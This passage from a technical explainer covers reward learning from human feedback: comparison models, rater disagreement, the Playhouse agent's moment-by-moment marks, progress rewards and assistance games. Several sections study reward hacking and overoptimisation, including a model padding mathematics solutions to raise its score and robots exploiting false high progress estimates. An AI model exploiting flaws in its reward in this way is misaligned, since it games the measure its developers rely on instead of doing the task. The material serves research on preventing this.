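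This lets an agent combine different kinds of feedback. Suppose a robot initially considers it equally likely that its owner cares mainly about speed or mainly about her laptop. Carrying a cup straight over the laptop is worth 1 more than taking a detour under the speed hypothesis, while the detour is worth 2 more under the laptop hypothesis. She watches both routes and prefers the detour. That choice has a probability of 0.27 under the speed hypothesis and 0.88 under the laptop hypothesis, so the probability of the laptop hypothesis rises from 50% to 77%. Later she pushes the arm off the direct route and onto the detour. If the robot treats this as another choice between the same two routes, the probability of the laptop hypothesis rises to 91%.

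A comparison records the options the person chose between, but with other kinds of feedback the robot usually has to guess them, and it may guess wrong. If the owner pushed the arm because it was blocking her view, for example, the robot has learned something false about laptops. Jeon and colleagues warn that a robot with a wrong model of the person may infer a worse reward than a designer would have written by hand.

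They also tested which kind of feedback to ask for. In their small test environments, demonstrations were the most informative at first, when the robot knew little about the reward, and comparisons became more informative later. This fits the practice of imitating people first and learning from their judgements afterwards.

Comparisons have become the standard feedback for language models, largely because they are simple to collect and learn from. In *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning*, Metz, Lindner and colleagues (2024) surveyed 141 papers and consider comparisons a very limited form of feedback. For example, a person who chooses attempt A over attempt B cannot show through that choice that B was fine except for the laptop.

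### One utility for many people

Reward models usually pool the choices of many raters, as if they all shared one utility function. If 60% of raters firmly prefer brief answers and 40% firmly prefer detailed ones, the fitted reward gap is ln(60/40) ≈ 0.4, which represents a mild preference for brevity that no rater holds. An agent trained by reinforcement learning simply to maximise this reward will give brief answers every time, even though 40% of raters prefer detailed ones.

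Sometimes no utility fits the pooled choices at all. Suppose three raters rank three styles of answer as follows:

- Ann: brief, chatty, formal
- Bob: chatty, formal, brief
- Cai: formal, brief, chatty

Two of the three raters prefer brief to chatty, two prefer chatty to formal, and two prefer formal to brief. To predict these majorities, the utility difference in each comparison would have to be ln 2 ≈ 0.69, but the three differences form a cycle, so they must sum to zero. The model's best fit therefore gives all three styles the same utility, even though every rater has clear preferences.

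In practice, raters differ. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues, 2025) cites research in which raters interpreted the same principles differently. It also cites research in which people changed their answers when they believed that an AI system would learn from them. Some overrode their own judgement to teach the system a norm they thought it should have. Jeon and colleagues describe how to combine different people's preferences ethically as an open problem, and a better-fitting statistical model would not solve it.

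### Hard judgements look like weak preferences

The Bradley–Terry model also assumes that people's errors depend only on the utility gap, but some large differences are hard to see. Suppose raters compare two long answers, one correct and one with a serious factual error. Many miss the error, and only 60% choose the correct answer. When they compare a neatly laid-out answer with the same words in a solid block, 90% choose the neat one. The fitted utility gap is 0.4 for accuracy and 2.2 for layout.

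The resulting reward model gives layout more than five times as much weight as accuracy. Every rater might put accuracy first if someone pointed out the error, but the model cannot distinguish differences that raters don't care about from those they didn't notice. An agent trained on this reward has an incentive to improve its layout and neglect its facts. The 10% allowance for random answers does not help, because it applies equally to easy and hard pairs. More raters would not help either if they all miss the same errors. Giving raters more time, expertise or tools for checking facts would work better.

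### Judging outcomes or decisions

Another problem with short clips is that people may judge how wisely the agent acted instead of what happened. Researchers usually assume that people compare the *partial return* of two clips, the sum of the rewards within each. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022) propose in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* that people respond to *regret*, how far the agent's decisions fell short of the best ones available.

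Suppose a robot loses 1 unit of reward for every step it takes until it reaches the person who asked for a cup. It starts five steps away. In one clip it takes two steps towards her, and in the other it takes two steps in the opposite direction. Both clips have a partial return of −2, so the usual model predicts a 50–50 split. If nothing is left to chance, the regret of a clip is

*V*(start) − [partial return + *V*(end)],

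where *V* is the best total reward the robot can still collect from a given position. For the sensible clip this is −5 − (−2 − 3) = 0. For the other it is −5 − (−2 − 7) = 4. The regret model applies the Bradley–Terry formula to the difference and predicts that 98% of people will prefer the sensible clip, which is surely closer to the truth.

Another weakness of the partial-return model is that comparisons between clips of equal length cannot distinguish rewards that differ by a constant at every step. If a designer adds 2 to the reward for every step, both clips gain the same amount, so the predicted choices stay the same. But the robot now earns 1 for each step instead of losing 1, so its best policy is to wander forever and never deliver the cup.

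Knox and colleagues tested both models on 1,812 choices by 50 people, who compared short clips of a delivery van in a grid of streets after learning what each event was worth. The average prediction loss was 0.62 for partial return and 0.57 for regret. Always predicting even odds would give 0.69, so regret did better but neither model predicted individual choices very well. People could also call a pair equal, and the loss on a tie is at least 0.69 under any model. Both models led to near-optimal driving when there was plenty of data, but the regret model did so more often when there was little.

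Using regret assumes that raters know what the best decision would have been. This assumption is reasonable for a van on a small map but doubtful in areas like medical advice, where a rater may not know which treatment was best.

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tried to change how people compare clips rather than change the preference model. In one experiment they taught people to judge clips by partial return or by regret, and people's choices moved towards the model they had been taught. Training in regret also led to better learned rewards, but training in partial return did not. In an unfamiliar game, only those taught partial return still followed their training. The researchers suspect that working out regret in a new setting had exhausted the others. Changing only the wording of the question is much easier, but it had a significant effect only in some settings.

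### Two answers or two long interactions

Comparisons between a chat model's answers avoid many of these difficulties. Both answers respond to the same prompt, so neither benefits from an easier start. The rater can read each one in full and reread it. Knox and colleagues point out that partial return and regret predict the same preferences when two clips have the same start, both run to the end of the task, and involve no chance. Two complete answers to one prompt meet these conditions if the conversation stops there. If it continues, the rater has to predict where each answer would lead, and a good clarifying question may look worse than a confident guess.

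Two five-minute interactions in the Playhouse are far harder to compare. *Improving Multimodal Interactive Agents with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* likens the task to comparing apples with oranges, since each episode has its own rooms, conversation and instructions. The paper considers starting both episodes in the same state and asking the setter to attempt the same interaction twice. But real robots rarely get identical starting conditions, and long interactions diverge anyway. Suppose one agent fetches a ball promptly, so the setter moves on to something harder, which the agent fails. The other agent takes four minutes to find the ball and has no failures, mainly because it was too slow to reach the harder request.

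Comparing whole episodes is also inefficient. A rater would spend ten minutes watching two episodes to make one choice, and that choice would not identify the moments that mattered. Christiano and colleagues' contractors could have made 120 to 200 choices in the same time. Cutting the episodes into two-second clips would not solve the problem, because a clip of a robot walking past a red ball means little without the instruction. The Playhouse team instead asked people to judge moments within a single episode.

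According to Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, developers do not yet widely use comparisons of multi-turn interactions to train language models. As these models take on longer tasks, their developers will face the difficulty the Playhouse team described.

### A formal definition of reward hacking

Learned rewards are open to reward hacking too, because they only approximate what people want. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave the first formal definition of this problem. Let *J*₁(π) be the average total reward of policy π under the true reward, and *J*₂(π) the same under the *proxy* that stands in for it. The pair of rewards is *hackable* if there are two policies π and π′ such that

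*J*₁(π) > *J*₁(π′) but *J*₂(π) < *J*₂(π′).

In words, some change of policy raises the proxy while lowering the true reward.

Their example is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, where each clean room is worth 1 to the owner. If the proxy rewards only the attic, the pair is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning the other two rooms. If the proxy rewards the attic and the bedroom equally and ignores the kitchen, the pair is unhackable, as long as the robot either always cleans a given room or never does.

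The pair becomes hackable if the robot can also choose at random. A policy that cleans the attic half the time and nothing else scores 0.5 on both rewards. A policy that always cleans the kitchen and cleans the attic 40% of the time scores lower on the proxy (0.4) but higher on the true reward (1.4). Skalse and colleagues proved that when every policy is available, including random ones, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two rewards treats all policies as equally good.

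No reward model trained on a finite sample of choices is likely to meet that standard. A hackable reward may still never be hacked, though, because the definition counts any pair of policies that the two rewards rank in opposite orders, even if training would never find them. Skalse and colleagues say their definition is arguably too strict, since a robot learning to wash dishes is very unlikely to find a policy that solves climate change and neglects the dishes.

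*Correlated Proxies* (2024) offers a more practical definition of reward hacking. It starts from a base policy, such as typical human driving, under which the proxy and the true reward tend to be correlated. Hacking occurs if optimising the proxy produces a policy with less true reward than the base policy. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) uses this definition to prove a guarantee for its method of correcting a reward with feedback. That guarantee would be impossible in most cases under the stricter definition. However, it ensures only that the agent will do no worse than the base policy.

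### How true reward rises and then falls

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured how much damage optimising a learned reward does. Human judgements were too expensive for the number of measurements they needed, so they used a large reward model in place of human judges. They treated its scores as the true reward and trained smaller proxy models on its choices between pairs of answers. They then optimised language models against the proxies and tracked both the proxy scores and the true reward.

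They measured optimisation by how far the new policy π had drifted from the original policy π₀, using the *Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence*,

*K* = E[ln(π(*y*)/π₀(*y*))],

where *y* is an answer drawn from π. The simplest way to optimise is *best-of-n*, which generates *n* answers and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. Its drift is ln *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*. With *d* = √*K*, the true reward followed

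*R* = *d*(α − β*d*) for best-of-*n*, and *R* = *d*(α − β ln *d*) for reinforcement learning,

where α and β depend on the proxy. Take α = 1 and β = 0.25 as an illustration. Under best-of-*n*, the true reward peaks at *d* = 2, which corresponds to choosing the best of about 150 answers. Beyond that point, a more thorough search for high-scoring answers produces worse ones. The researchers chose the best-of-*n* formula using values of *n* up to 1,000, and it still held at 60,000.

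Random errors in the proxy cannot explain the fall. Suppose the proxy equals the true reward plus independent noise, and the reward and noise are normally distributed with equal variance. On average, half of any gain in the proxy score is then real and half is noise, so the true reward rises more slowly than the proxy but never declines. A decline needs another kind of error, such as a reward model overrating answers more as they get longer.

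The problem also occurs in some newer methods that have no separate reward model and instead adjust a language model directly to make the answers people chose more likely. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the results of these methods follow the same formula as those of reinforcement learning, using GPT-4's judgements in place of the true reward. Correcting for answer length did not stop the decline and may have made it worse, so length was not the only flaw that training exploited.

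### More comparisons, fresh comparisons and limits on drift

Gao and colleagues found that reward models were barely better than chance with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, and that more data helped after that. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, worked out how much. With *M* comparisons and a limit of *K* on the drift, the achievable gain in true reward grows roughly as

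√min(ln *M*, *K*).

This is because *M* comparisons cover at most 2*M* answers. If the quality of answers follows a bell curve, the best of *N* answers is on average at most √(2 ln *N*) standard deviations better than a typical one, a bound that grows very slowly with *N*.

The researchers tested the law with up to 300,000 comparisons, again using a large reward model in place of people. For their smallest proxy, a curve based on √(ln *M*) explained 99.2% of the variation in the best true reward, a curve based on ln *M* explained 99.0%, and a straight line in *M* explained 57.1%. The slow growth is therefore more certain than the exact formula. The pattern also held when random noise changed a third of the choices.

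This law suggests that collecting more of the same data will do little to solve over-optimisation. Going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises √(ln *M*) by only 40%, and doubling it would take 600⁴, or about 130 billion, comparisons. The law also implies that the limit on drift should grow in proportion to ln *M*, so a team that squares its number of comparisons can allow about twice the drift.

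Developers often limit drift with a penalty, training the agent to maximise

E[predicted reward] − λ*K*.

The best policy then multiplies the original probability of each answer by exp(predicted reward/λ) and rescales. If the original policy gave two answers equally often and their predicted rewards differ by 1, the new policy gives the higher-scoring answer 73% of the time with λ = 1, and 98% of the time with λ = 0.25. The penalty keeps the agent near the kinds of answers on which the reward model trained, but it does not make the reward model more accurate. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, the penalty had an effect similar to stopping training early. It did not measurably improve the true reward for a given amount of drift from the original policy, although they caution that this may depend on their training settings.

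Another remedy is to train several reward models and trust a high score only when they agree. Aouad and colleagues cite evidence that this reduces over-optimisation. The method cannot remove faults that all the models share, such as a bias towards neat layout learned from the same raters.

New comparisons address the cause more directly. When an agent discovers a behaviour that the reward model overrates, people can compare that behaviour with others, and training on those comparisons can correct the model. Christiano and colleagues report that collecting comparisons throughout training improved their agents and prevented them from exploiting weaknesses in the learned reward. Aouad and colleagues' law assumes that pairs are chosen without regard to the results of earlier comparisons, so it does not rule out larger gains from this approach. They leave choosing pairs based on earlier results,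 and tests with real people, to future work.

Collecting new data for an interactive agent takes a lot of work, because people have to interact with each new version of the agent and judge what it did. Skalse and colleagues recommend using learned rewards only to train a policy in a safe, controlled setting, and then checking the policy itself before anyone relies on it.

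## Marking progress and mistakes within one interaction

Whole Playhouse interactions differ too much to compare fairly, so the researchers asked people to judge moments within a single recording. A rater can mark the moment when the solver picks up the right toy or enters the wrong room. *Improving Multimodal Interactive Agents with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* collected 5,104,000 of these marks and trained a reward model on them. An agent that practised with this reward came close to human players' success rate in live, open-ended interactions, without any programmed reward.

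### Five million marks

The team recorded people giving instructions to other people and to an agent trained by imitation. In some episodes, a second person watched the agent, took control of its body when it failed, finished the task and handed control back. These episodes contain both mistakes and their corrections.

Raters watched the recordings from the solver's point of view, with the conversation alongside, and could move backwards and forwards through them. They placed a positive mark when the solver completed an instruction or made progress towards completing one, and a negative mark when it made a clear mistake or did something irrelevant. For the instruction "put the orange duck on the shelf in the bedroom", the guidance lists picking up the duck, moving into the bedroom and placing the duck on the shelf as positive events. Picking up another object or wandering into another room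 is negative. Raters also marked whether each of the solver's remarks was correct and relevant.

A five-minute episode received 14 marks on average, usually from a single rater. The 364,690 marked episodes come to about three and a half years of play. DeepMind says the whole project recorded more than 25 years.

### Turning marks into a utility

The researchers treat each mark as a preference between an earlier and a later moment. They assume that a rater who places a positive mark between times *t*₁ and *t*₂ prefers the situation at *t*₂, and that a rater who places a negative mark prefers the situation at *t*₁. They call this the *inter-temporal Bradley–Terry model* because it applies the Bradley–Terry formula to two points in time instead of two separate behaviours.

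A network assigns a utility *U*(*t*) to everything the solver has seen and heard up to time *t*. For each pair of times with *t*₁ before *t*₂, the loss is

- −ln σ(*U*(*t*₂) − *U*(*t*₁)) if all the marks between them are positive;
- −ln σ(*U*(*t*₁) − *U*(*t*₂)) if all the marks between them are negative;
- *C* × (*U*(*t*₂) − *U*(*t*₁))² if there are no marks between them, where *C* is a constant;
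- zero if there are marks of both kinds.

The first two lines are the standard loss for learning from comparisons. (The paper's main equation has an unusual sign convention, but its pseudocode matches this version.) The third line keeps the utility roughly level while nothing worth marking happens.

A single mark labels many pairs. If 40 unmarked steps come before it and 40 come after, it supplies 40 × 40 = 1,600 preferences. The mark also doesn't have to be placed exactly. If the rater clicks two steps late, only the pairs that start in those two steps get the wrong label, so 95% of the 1,600 are still correct.

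### Turning the utility into a reward

The agent's reward at each step is the change in utility:

*r*ₜ = *U*(*t* + 1) − *U*(*t*).

Here is a short episode with invented utilities, in which the solver has to put the orange duck on the bedroom shelf.

| What the solver does | Mark | Utility afterwards | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Receives the instruction | none | 0.2 | |
| Picks up the duck | positive | 1.7 | +1.5 |
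| Carries it into the pantry | negative | 1.1 | −0.6 |
| Enters the bedroom | positive | 2.2 | +1.1 |
| Knocks over a lamp | negative | 1.8 | −0.4 |
| Puts the duck on the shelf | positive | 3.7 | +1.9 |

The rewards add up to 3.5, which is the final utility minus the first (3.7 − 0.2), because the utilities in between cancel. An agent that keeps picking up the duck and dropping it gains no reward overall if each drop lowers the utility by as much as each pick-up raises it.

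Reward shaping also uses differences like these, but its bonuses only guide an agent towards some other reward. The Playhouse had no other reward, so the final utility had to count towards the agent's total reward. Errors in the utility could therefore change the agent's goal as well as slow its learning.

### Training the reward model and the agent

The reward model started as a copy of the imitation-trained agent with an extra output for the utility. While it learned from the marks, it also kept learning to predict what human players did next (behavioural cloning) and to tell which images and instructions belonged together. The researchers found that these extra tasks improved the reward model. One likely reason is that only about 1% of steps have a mark, while behavioural cloning gives the network something to learn from at every step.

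The team also created artificial failures in a third of the episodes, either by swapping the setter's instruction for one from another episode or by replacing something the solver said with an unrelated remark. Competent behaviour then no longer matched the instruction, so the network could not do well by rewarding smooth movement and ignoring the words.

They also tried a more direct model that predicted whether a rater would place a positive mark, a negative mark or none at each step. During training, the agent received a reward of 1, −1 or 0 drawn at random from these predictions. The resulting agent beat the pure imitator but did significantly worse than the one trained on utilities. This may have several causes. The direct model has to predict the exact step at which a rater clicked, so a slightly late click counts as an error. The random draws also add noise to the reward. And the predicted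 marks need not cancel out, so the agent might collect a positive mark each time it picked up the same duck.

The agent then practised against replays of recorded setters while continuing to imitate people. Its average reward rose by similar amounts in training episodes and held-out episodes, so it had not just memorised particular instructions. However, a rising reward can't show that the reward model is right.

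### Close to human players, and better at towers

People's judgements of live interactions are better evidence, because the reward model played no part in them. Setters gave the agent an average of 3.5 instructions per five-minute episode and reported whether it had succeeded. It succeeded 89% of the time. The paper describes this as 93% of the human rate in some places and 92% in others, which implies that human solvers succeeded about 96% of the time. The agent trained by imitation alone did significantly worse, and an agent of the same design had succeeded just over 70% of the time the year before. The new agent was also quicker, especially at instructions that involved moving things.

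On the scripted positioning test, the imitator stopped improving after about 700,000 training updates. Training with the learned reward then roughly doubled its success rate. The researchers also built agents with 5, 18, 71 and 165 million parameters. The learned reward helped at every size, and the 71-million-parameter agent trained with it beat a 165-million-parameter imitator. Over this range, doubling the size of the network helped less than using the marks. The learned reward improved question answering less than it improved moving objects.

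Finally, the team repeated the process for one kind of request, building a tower. They collected 55,000 episodes with the imitation agent, marked them, and trained a new agent. They then collected and marked another 66,000 episodes with that agent and trained a second one. When people judged the agents on a set of tower-building scenarios, the imitator succeeded 28% of the time, the first new agent 57% and the second 72%. The second agent did better than the human players the imitator had learned from, who succeeded 61% of the time, but this took 121,000 extra episodes for a single type of task.

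### When the right step looks like a setback

Suppose a crate fills the shelf where the duck should go. The solver has to move the crate first, but the guidance lists picking up anything other than the duck as a negative event. A careful rater would see why the solver picked up the crate, but a hurried one might mark it as a mistake. After many such marks, the reward model may treat handling other objects as a mistake in general. The researchers warn that their agents may be short-sighted in this way, avoiding an action that raters have often marked as a mistake even when it is the only way to reach the goal.

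In principle, the cancelling rewards should protect against this. If the agent loses 1 unit of utility by moving the crate and then gains 2 by placing the duck, it has a net gain of 1. But the agent's training multiplied rewards by 0.96 for every step of delay. At about four steps a second, a reward ten seconds away counts for about a fifth of its value (0.96⁴⁰ ≈ 0.20). The whole sequence is then worth −1 + 0.2 × 2 = −0.6, so the agent does better to leave the crate alone. Discounting also weakens the protection against loops. An agent that gains 1 unit by picking up a duck and loses that unit ten seconds later by dropping it still has a discounted gain of 0.8. Better marks therefore wouldn't remove all of the agent's short-sightedness, because some of it comes from the discount.

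*ProCredit* (Ma, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) measured how much discounting hurts language-model agents that operate simulated apps. Its reward has the same form as the Playhouse's, but a program replaces the raters. After each turn, the program reruns the tests that decide whether the task is complete, and the agent earns half the change in the fraction of tests passed. Suppose a user wants a wake-up alarm moved earlier and two other alarms switched off. An agent that only reads the list of alarms earns nothing. An agent that moves the first alarm but switches off only one of the others also fails the task, but it earns a third of a point for passing two of the three tests.

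With the smallest of three models, this reward led to a completion rate of 71.5%, compared with 67.5% for the best method that used only final success. Adding the same progress to the score for the whole attempt, without crediting particular turns, gave 65.4%. The gain therefore came from knowing *when* progress happened, which supports the Playhouse team's decision to mark moments. A discount of 0.95 per turn lowered the completion rate by about 3, 10 and 13 percentage points for the smallest, middle and largest models. With the discount, early turns in a long successful attempt earned less than those in a short one, so the agents learned to take fewer turns. They lost accuracy mainly on the harder tasks, which needed more turns.

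Another approach is to learn the value of a step from the eventual outcome, so that no rater has to recognise a useful detour. In *AgentPRM*, Xi, Liao and colleagues (2025) give the example of an agent that has to leave a web page to log in before it can post a comment there. Their reward model predicts the probability that the agent will eventually succeed, and learns how this probability changes from step to step. If the probability rises from 0.3 to 0.6 when the agent opens the login page, that step contributes +0.3. The researchers used such scores to choose among possible next actions in a simulated online shop. With the widest search, their model scored 76.0, while a version that did not learn the step-to-step changes scored 54.5. The difference was much smaller in a simple grid world, at 89.8 to 89.1.

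*π\*0.6* (Amin, Aniceto and colleagues, 2025) applies this idea to real robots that fold laundry, assemble boxes and make espresso. People label each attempt as a success or failure, and sometimes take over to correct a mistake. A network then learns to predict how many steps remain before success. The predicted number rises when the robot makes a mistake, even though nobody has marked that moment. The robot's policy learns from all the recorded actions, each labelled by whether it did better than the network predicted, and then acts with the label set to "better". On some of the hardest tasks, this more than doubled the work completed per hour and roughly halved the failure rate.

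Learning from outcomes works here because the robots had already learned a lot by imitation. The Playhouse imitator was also good enough to learn this way. At its success rate of 70%, each verdict carries about 0.88 bits of information, close to the maximum of 1. But outcome-based estimates can still undervalue useful steps, because they predict what the *current* agent will achieve. If it usually drops the duck after moving the crate, moving the crate will get a low estimate until the agent handles ducks better.

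A third remedy is available when something else can detect success. *Event2Reward* (2026) adds progress differences to a separate reward for completing the task, using the discounted formula from reward shaping. In *Progress Reward Model for Reinforcement Learning via Large Language Models*, a language model writes the progress function as code, which is used in the same way. If the progress score is zero at the end of every episode, a poor estimate of progress can slow learning but cannot change which policy is best.

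### A scratch and a smash get the same mark

Raters could say whether something was good or bad, but not how good or bad. Suppose two solvers each pick up a cup, then one scratches it and the other smashes it. Both recordings get a positive mark followed by a negative one. Utilities of 0, 1 and 0.9 for the start, the pickup and the damage would fit the marks in either recording, as would 0, 1 and −5. The loss ignores any pair of moments with both kinds of mark between them, so the marks never show whether the solver ended up better or worse off than it started.

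The size of a utility gap depends largely on how consistently raters mark an event, rather than on how important the event is. Suppose 98% of the marks for picking up the right object are positive. Ignoring the other parts of the loss, the best-fitting gap is ln(98/2) ≈ 3.9. If raters disagree about whether the solver finally put the object "near" enough, and 80% of their marks are positive, the gap is only ln(80/20) ≈ 1.4. The agent then gets almost three times as much reward for picking up the object as for finishing the task. Raters could be asked to score each event's importance, but different people would use the scale differently.

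Later systems often build the weights into their definition of progress. *Tracking Task Progress Through Errors and Recovery* (Wang, Niu and colleagues, 2026) divides two robot tasks, handling parcels and scanning medicine bottles, into stages and gives each stage a fixed share of the total. People labelled the video frames in which the robot made a mistake, such as dropping a bottle. The target for the progress estimate falls during those frames, no faster than it had been rising, and then climbs again as the robot recovers. If it had risen by 0.001 per frame to reach 0.4, a mistake lasting 100 frames could bring it down to 0.3. Because the drop depends on how long the mistake lasts, a quick accident lowers the target only slightly, even if the damage is expensive. The rule therefore suits the paper's dataset, in which every episode eventually ends in success, better than a home where the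 robot could break things.

*Not All Actions Contribute Equally* (2026) estimates the remaining distance to the goal and rewards each group of actions by how much it shortens that distance, with a bonus for success. *Grana* (2026) also uses estimated progress to decide how much an imitating policy should learn from each recorded action, instead of weighting all steps equally as plain behavioural cloning does. The tests in *ProCredit* all count equally, which Ma and colleagues list as a limitation. For example, turning off the wrong alarm may matter far more to a user than leaving an extra one on.

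### Behaviour that no rater has seen

The Playhouse researchers describe their reward model as *local*, meaning that its scores are useful only for behaviour similar to that of the agents it learned from. As training changes the agent, people have to mark its new behaviour, as they did in the two rounds of tower building. Continued imitation probably helped too, because it kept the agent's behaviour close to that of the humans in the recordings.

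A progress model can make serious errors outside this familiar region. *Robo-Dopamine* (2025) warns that robots exploring new situations may find false high scores and learn to exploit them. As a safeguard, its method estimates progress both forwards and backwards. The two estimates tend to agree in familiar situations but not in unfamiliar ones, so the system relies less on them when they disagree. This check won't catch an error that both estimates share.

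The way a system combines step scores can also create a loophole. *ScalePRM* (2025) trained a language model to solve mathematics problems, with 40% of the reward coming from the average score of its steps. Both the reward and the number of steps rose steadily as the model learned to pad its solutions. The Playhouse reward is less vulnerable to padding because a step that leaves the utility unchanged receives no reward.

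### Progress without human marks

Marking millions of moments by hand takes a lot of work, so most recent robotics research looks for easier ways to get labels. A common method assumes that progress rises steadily through a successful recording, so the frame at time *t* in a recording of length *T* gets the label *t*/*T*. The survey *Progress Reward Modeling for Robotic Learning* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) points out that real progress is uneven. A robot may spend a long time lining up a key and then open the door in an instant. The survey also notes that the current image may not be enough to judge progress. When a robot has several objects to put away, picking up the second looks much like picking up the first.

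Wang and colleagues' system keeps a memory of earlier images for this reason. If the scene fits either 20% or 80% progress, an average of 50% would be wrong, so the system instead chooses whichever likely value is closer to its previous estimate.

*Robometer* (Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026) uses the *t*/*T* labels for expert recordings but adds comparisons between different recordings, which the Playhouse team had avoided. People don't have to make these comparisons, because an expert's success automatically ranks above a failed attempt at the same task. The researchers also swap instructions, as the Playhouse team did, and play parts of successful videos backwards to imitate a robot undoing its work. The training data include over a million recordings from 21 types of robot. In several applications, robots trained with the resulting rewards succeeded 2.4 to 4.5 times as often as those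 using the best alternative. But reversed video is a crude substitute for real mistakes. As Wang and colleagues note, it can show physically implausible events and doesn't necessarily show how a robot recovers.

Zhang and colleagues stress that a reward can improve a robot's policy without accurately representing progress, and that an accurate estimate of progress may still be too slow or noisy to train with.

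Researchers have tried using other models to judge each step a language-model agent takes. *AgentProcessBench* (2026) compared 20 models with human labels and found that the models may lean towards positive labels and have trouble recognising neutral steps. A simple accuracy score can easily hide that bias. In the human-labelled test set that *SeekJudge* (2026) built for agents operating computers, only about 500 of roughly 5,000 steps are errors, so a judge that approved every step would be right about 90% of the time. *SeekJudge* therefore measures how well a judge finds the errors. *Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training* (2026) needs no step labels. It scores each step by comparing a language model before and after reinforcement learning, and these scores matched or beat those of competitive trained reward models on five sets of agent tasks.

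DeepMind has since moved away from marking individual moments. In *SIMA 2* (2025), its later game-playing agent practises new tasks, and the company's Gemini model scores each whole attempt from 0 to 100 based on a video. The score reflects unnecessary actions as well as success, but it doesn't show which actions were unnecessary. The scoring still depends partly on human judgement, because the researchers adjusted the scoring instructions until the scores agreed with human preferences on a small set of recordings.

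## Learning from the person the agent is working with

The person who set a task knows which cup they had in mind, but a rater watching a recording has to work it out. People who use an agent for their own purposes also know what they wanted, and many of them say so, unpaid, when they get something else. An agent can draw on this knowledge during a job by asking questions and watching what the user does. Its developers can also train it afterwards on how users reacted.

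### A reward that only one player knows

An *assistance game* models a person and an agent who work together towards a goal that only the person knows. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) defines it as a game for two players with identical payoffs. Let θ stand for the person's goal, and let *a*ᴴ and *a*ᴿ be what the person and the agent do at each step. Both players try to raise

*J* = E[Σₜ γᵗ⁻¹ *R*(*s*ₜ, *a*ₜᴴ, *a*ₜᴿ; θ)],

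where *s*ₜ is the state of the world and γ discounts later rewards. The person's actions can depend on θ. The agent's can depend only on what it has seen so far.

Ordinary inverse reinforcement learning assumes that the demonstrator is acting alone. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) contrasts this with assistance games, in which the agent's actions can change the outcome for the person. The person can therefore act purely to inform the agent, such as by pointing, and the agent can act purely to find out more. The agent's reward also depends on the goal, not on the person's opinion of the agent, so it gains nothing by sending the wrong file and convincing the user that it was the right one.

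The agent assigns a probability to each possible goal and updates it by Bayes' rule whenever the person does something:

*P*(θ | *a*ᴴ) ∝ *P*(θ) × *P*(*a*ᴴ | θ).

The last term is a model of how people with different goals behave. Like inverse reinforcement learning, an assistance game needs a source for this model, and an agent with a bad model will draw the wrong conclusions about the person's goals.

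### When a question is worth its cost

Suppose a user writes "email Sam the report", and the folder holds one report for March and one for April. The assistant initially considers them equally likely. It expects a user who wants the newer report to write just "the report" 80% of the time, and a user who wants the older one to do so 20% of the time. The probability that the user means April is then

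(0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.8.

Sending the right report is worth 10 to the user and sending the wrong one is worth nothing. The assistant also doesn't know whether the user prefers to open with "Hi" or "Hello". It considers these equally likely, and the right greeting is worth 0.2. Each question subtracts 1 for the user's time and annoyance.

| Question | Expected value without asking | Value once answered | Gain | Cost |
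|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which report? | 8 | 10 | 2 | 1 |
| "Hi" or "Hello"? | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 1 |

The assistant should ask about the report and guess the greeting. The gain in the table is the *value of information*, which is the expected result of the best action after hearing the answer minus the expected result of the best action now. This can differ greatly from the amount of uncertainty a question removes. The greeting question removes 1 bit and the report question removes 0.72 bits, so an assistant that always asked about what it was least sure of would start with the greeting.

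The right choice also depends on what happens after a mistake. Suppose the assistant can show the user a draft with the April report attached. There is a 20% chance that the user replies "no, I meant the other file", which reduces the value to the user by 2. Showing the draft is then worth 10 − 0.2 × 2 = 9.6 on average, compared with 10 − 1 = 9 for asking first. If the assistant instead sends the email immediately and nobody can recall it, asking first is better.

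Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026), in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, built an assistant that makes this calculation. A language model proposes several things the user might mean, scores each against the conversation, and simulates the user's answers to possible questions. The assistant asks only when the best question is worth more than acting immediately. It was tested in a simulated kitchen, where users had unstated preferences such as non-dairy milk. With examples of other users' preferences in its prompt, it satisfied 56% of new users' preferences. A model fine-tuned to ask questions satisfied about 44% and asked roughly five times as many questions. Without the examples, the new assistant only matched the preference satisfaction of an assistant that always asked, though it used about an eleventh of the questions.

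A separate test used ambiguous factual questions and simulated users, some of whom could correct a wrong answer. With a small language model, this was the only method that made fewer demands on the user overall when the user could make corrections. But it looks only one question ahead, so it can miss a question that is useful mainly because it sets up a better one.

Language models don't reliably make these judgements unaided. In the same work, GPT-5.4-mini asked very few questions when allowed more reasoning, apparently because it used the extra reasoning to compose its answer. In *Reference Games as a Testbed for the Alignment of Model Uncertainty*, Ali, Sieker and colleagues (2026) told three vision-language models to ask for clarification when they were unsure what a speaker was referring to. Even in this simple game, the models often failed to recognise their uncertainty and ask for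 suitable clarification.

### From collecting fruit to building houses

Woodward, Finn and Hausman (2019), in *Learning to Interactively Learn and Assist*, trained an assistant without giving it any rules for asking or inferring. Two artificial agents moved around a small grid with two kinds of object. One agent, the *principal*, was told which kind to collect. Both earned +1 for each correct object and −1 for each wrong one. When the principal received a penalty of 0.4 for each step it moved, the pair learned to let the assistant do nearly all the collecting. The assistant inferred which kind to collect from the principal's first moves, or from the principal standing still. Together they scored 3.6, while a principal working alone scored 1.2.

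In another version, each agent could see only the neighbouring squares. The assistant learned to step into the principal's view when it was unsure about an object, in effect asking about it, and the principal learned to answer by stepping closer only if the object was a good one.

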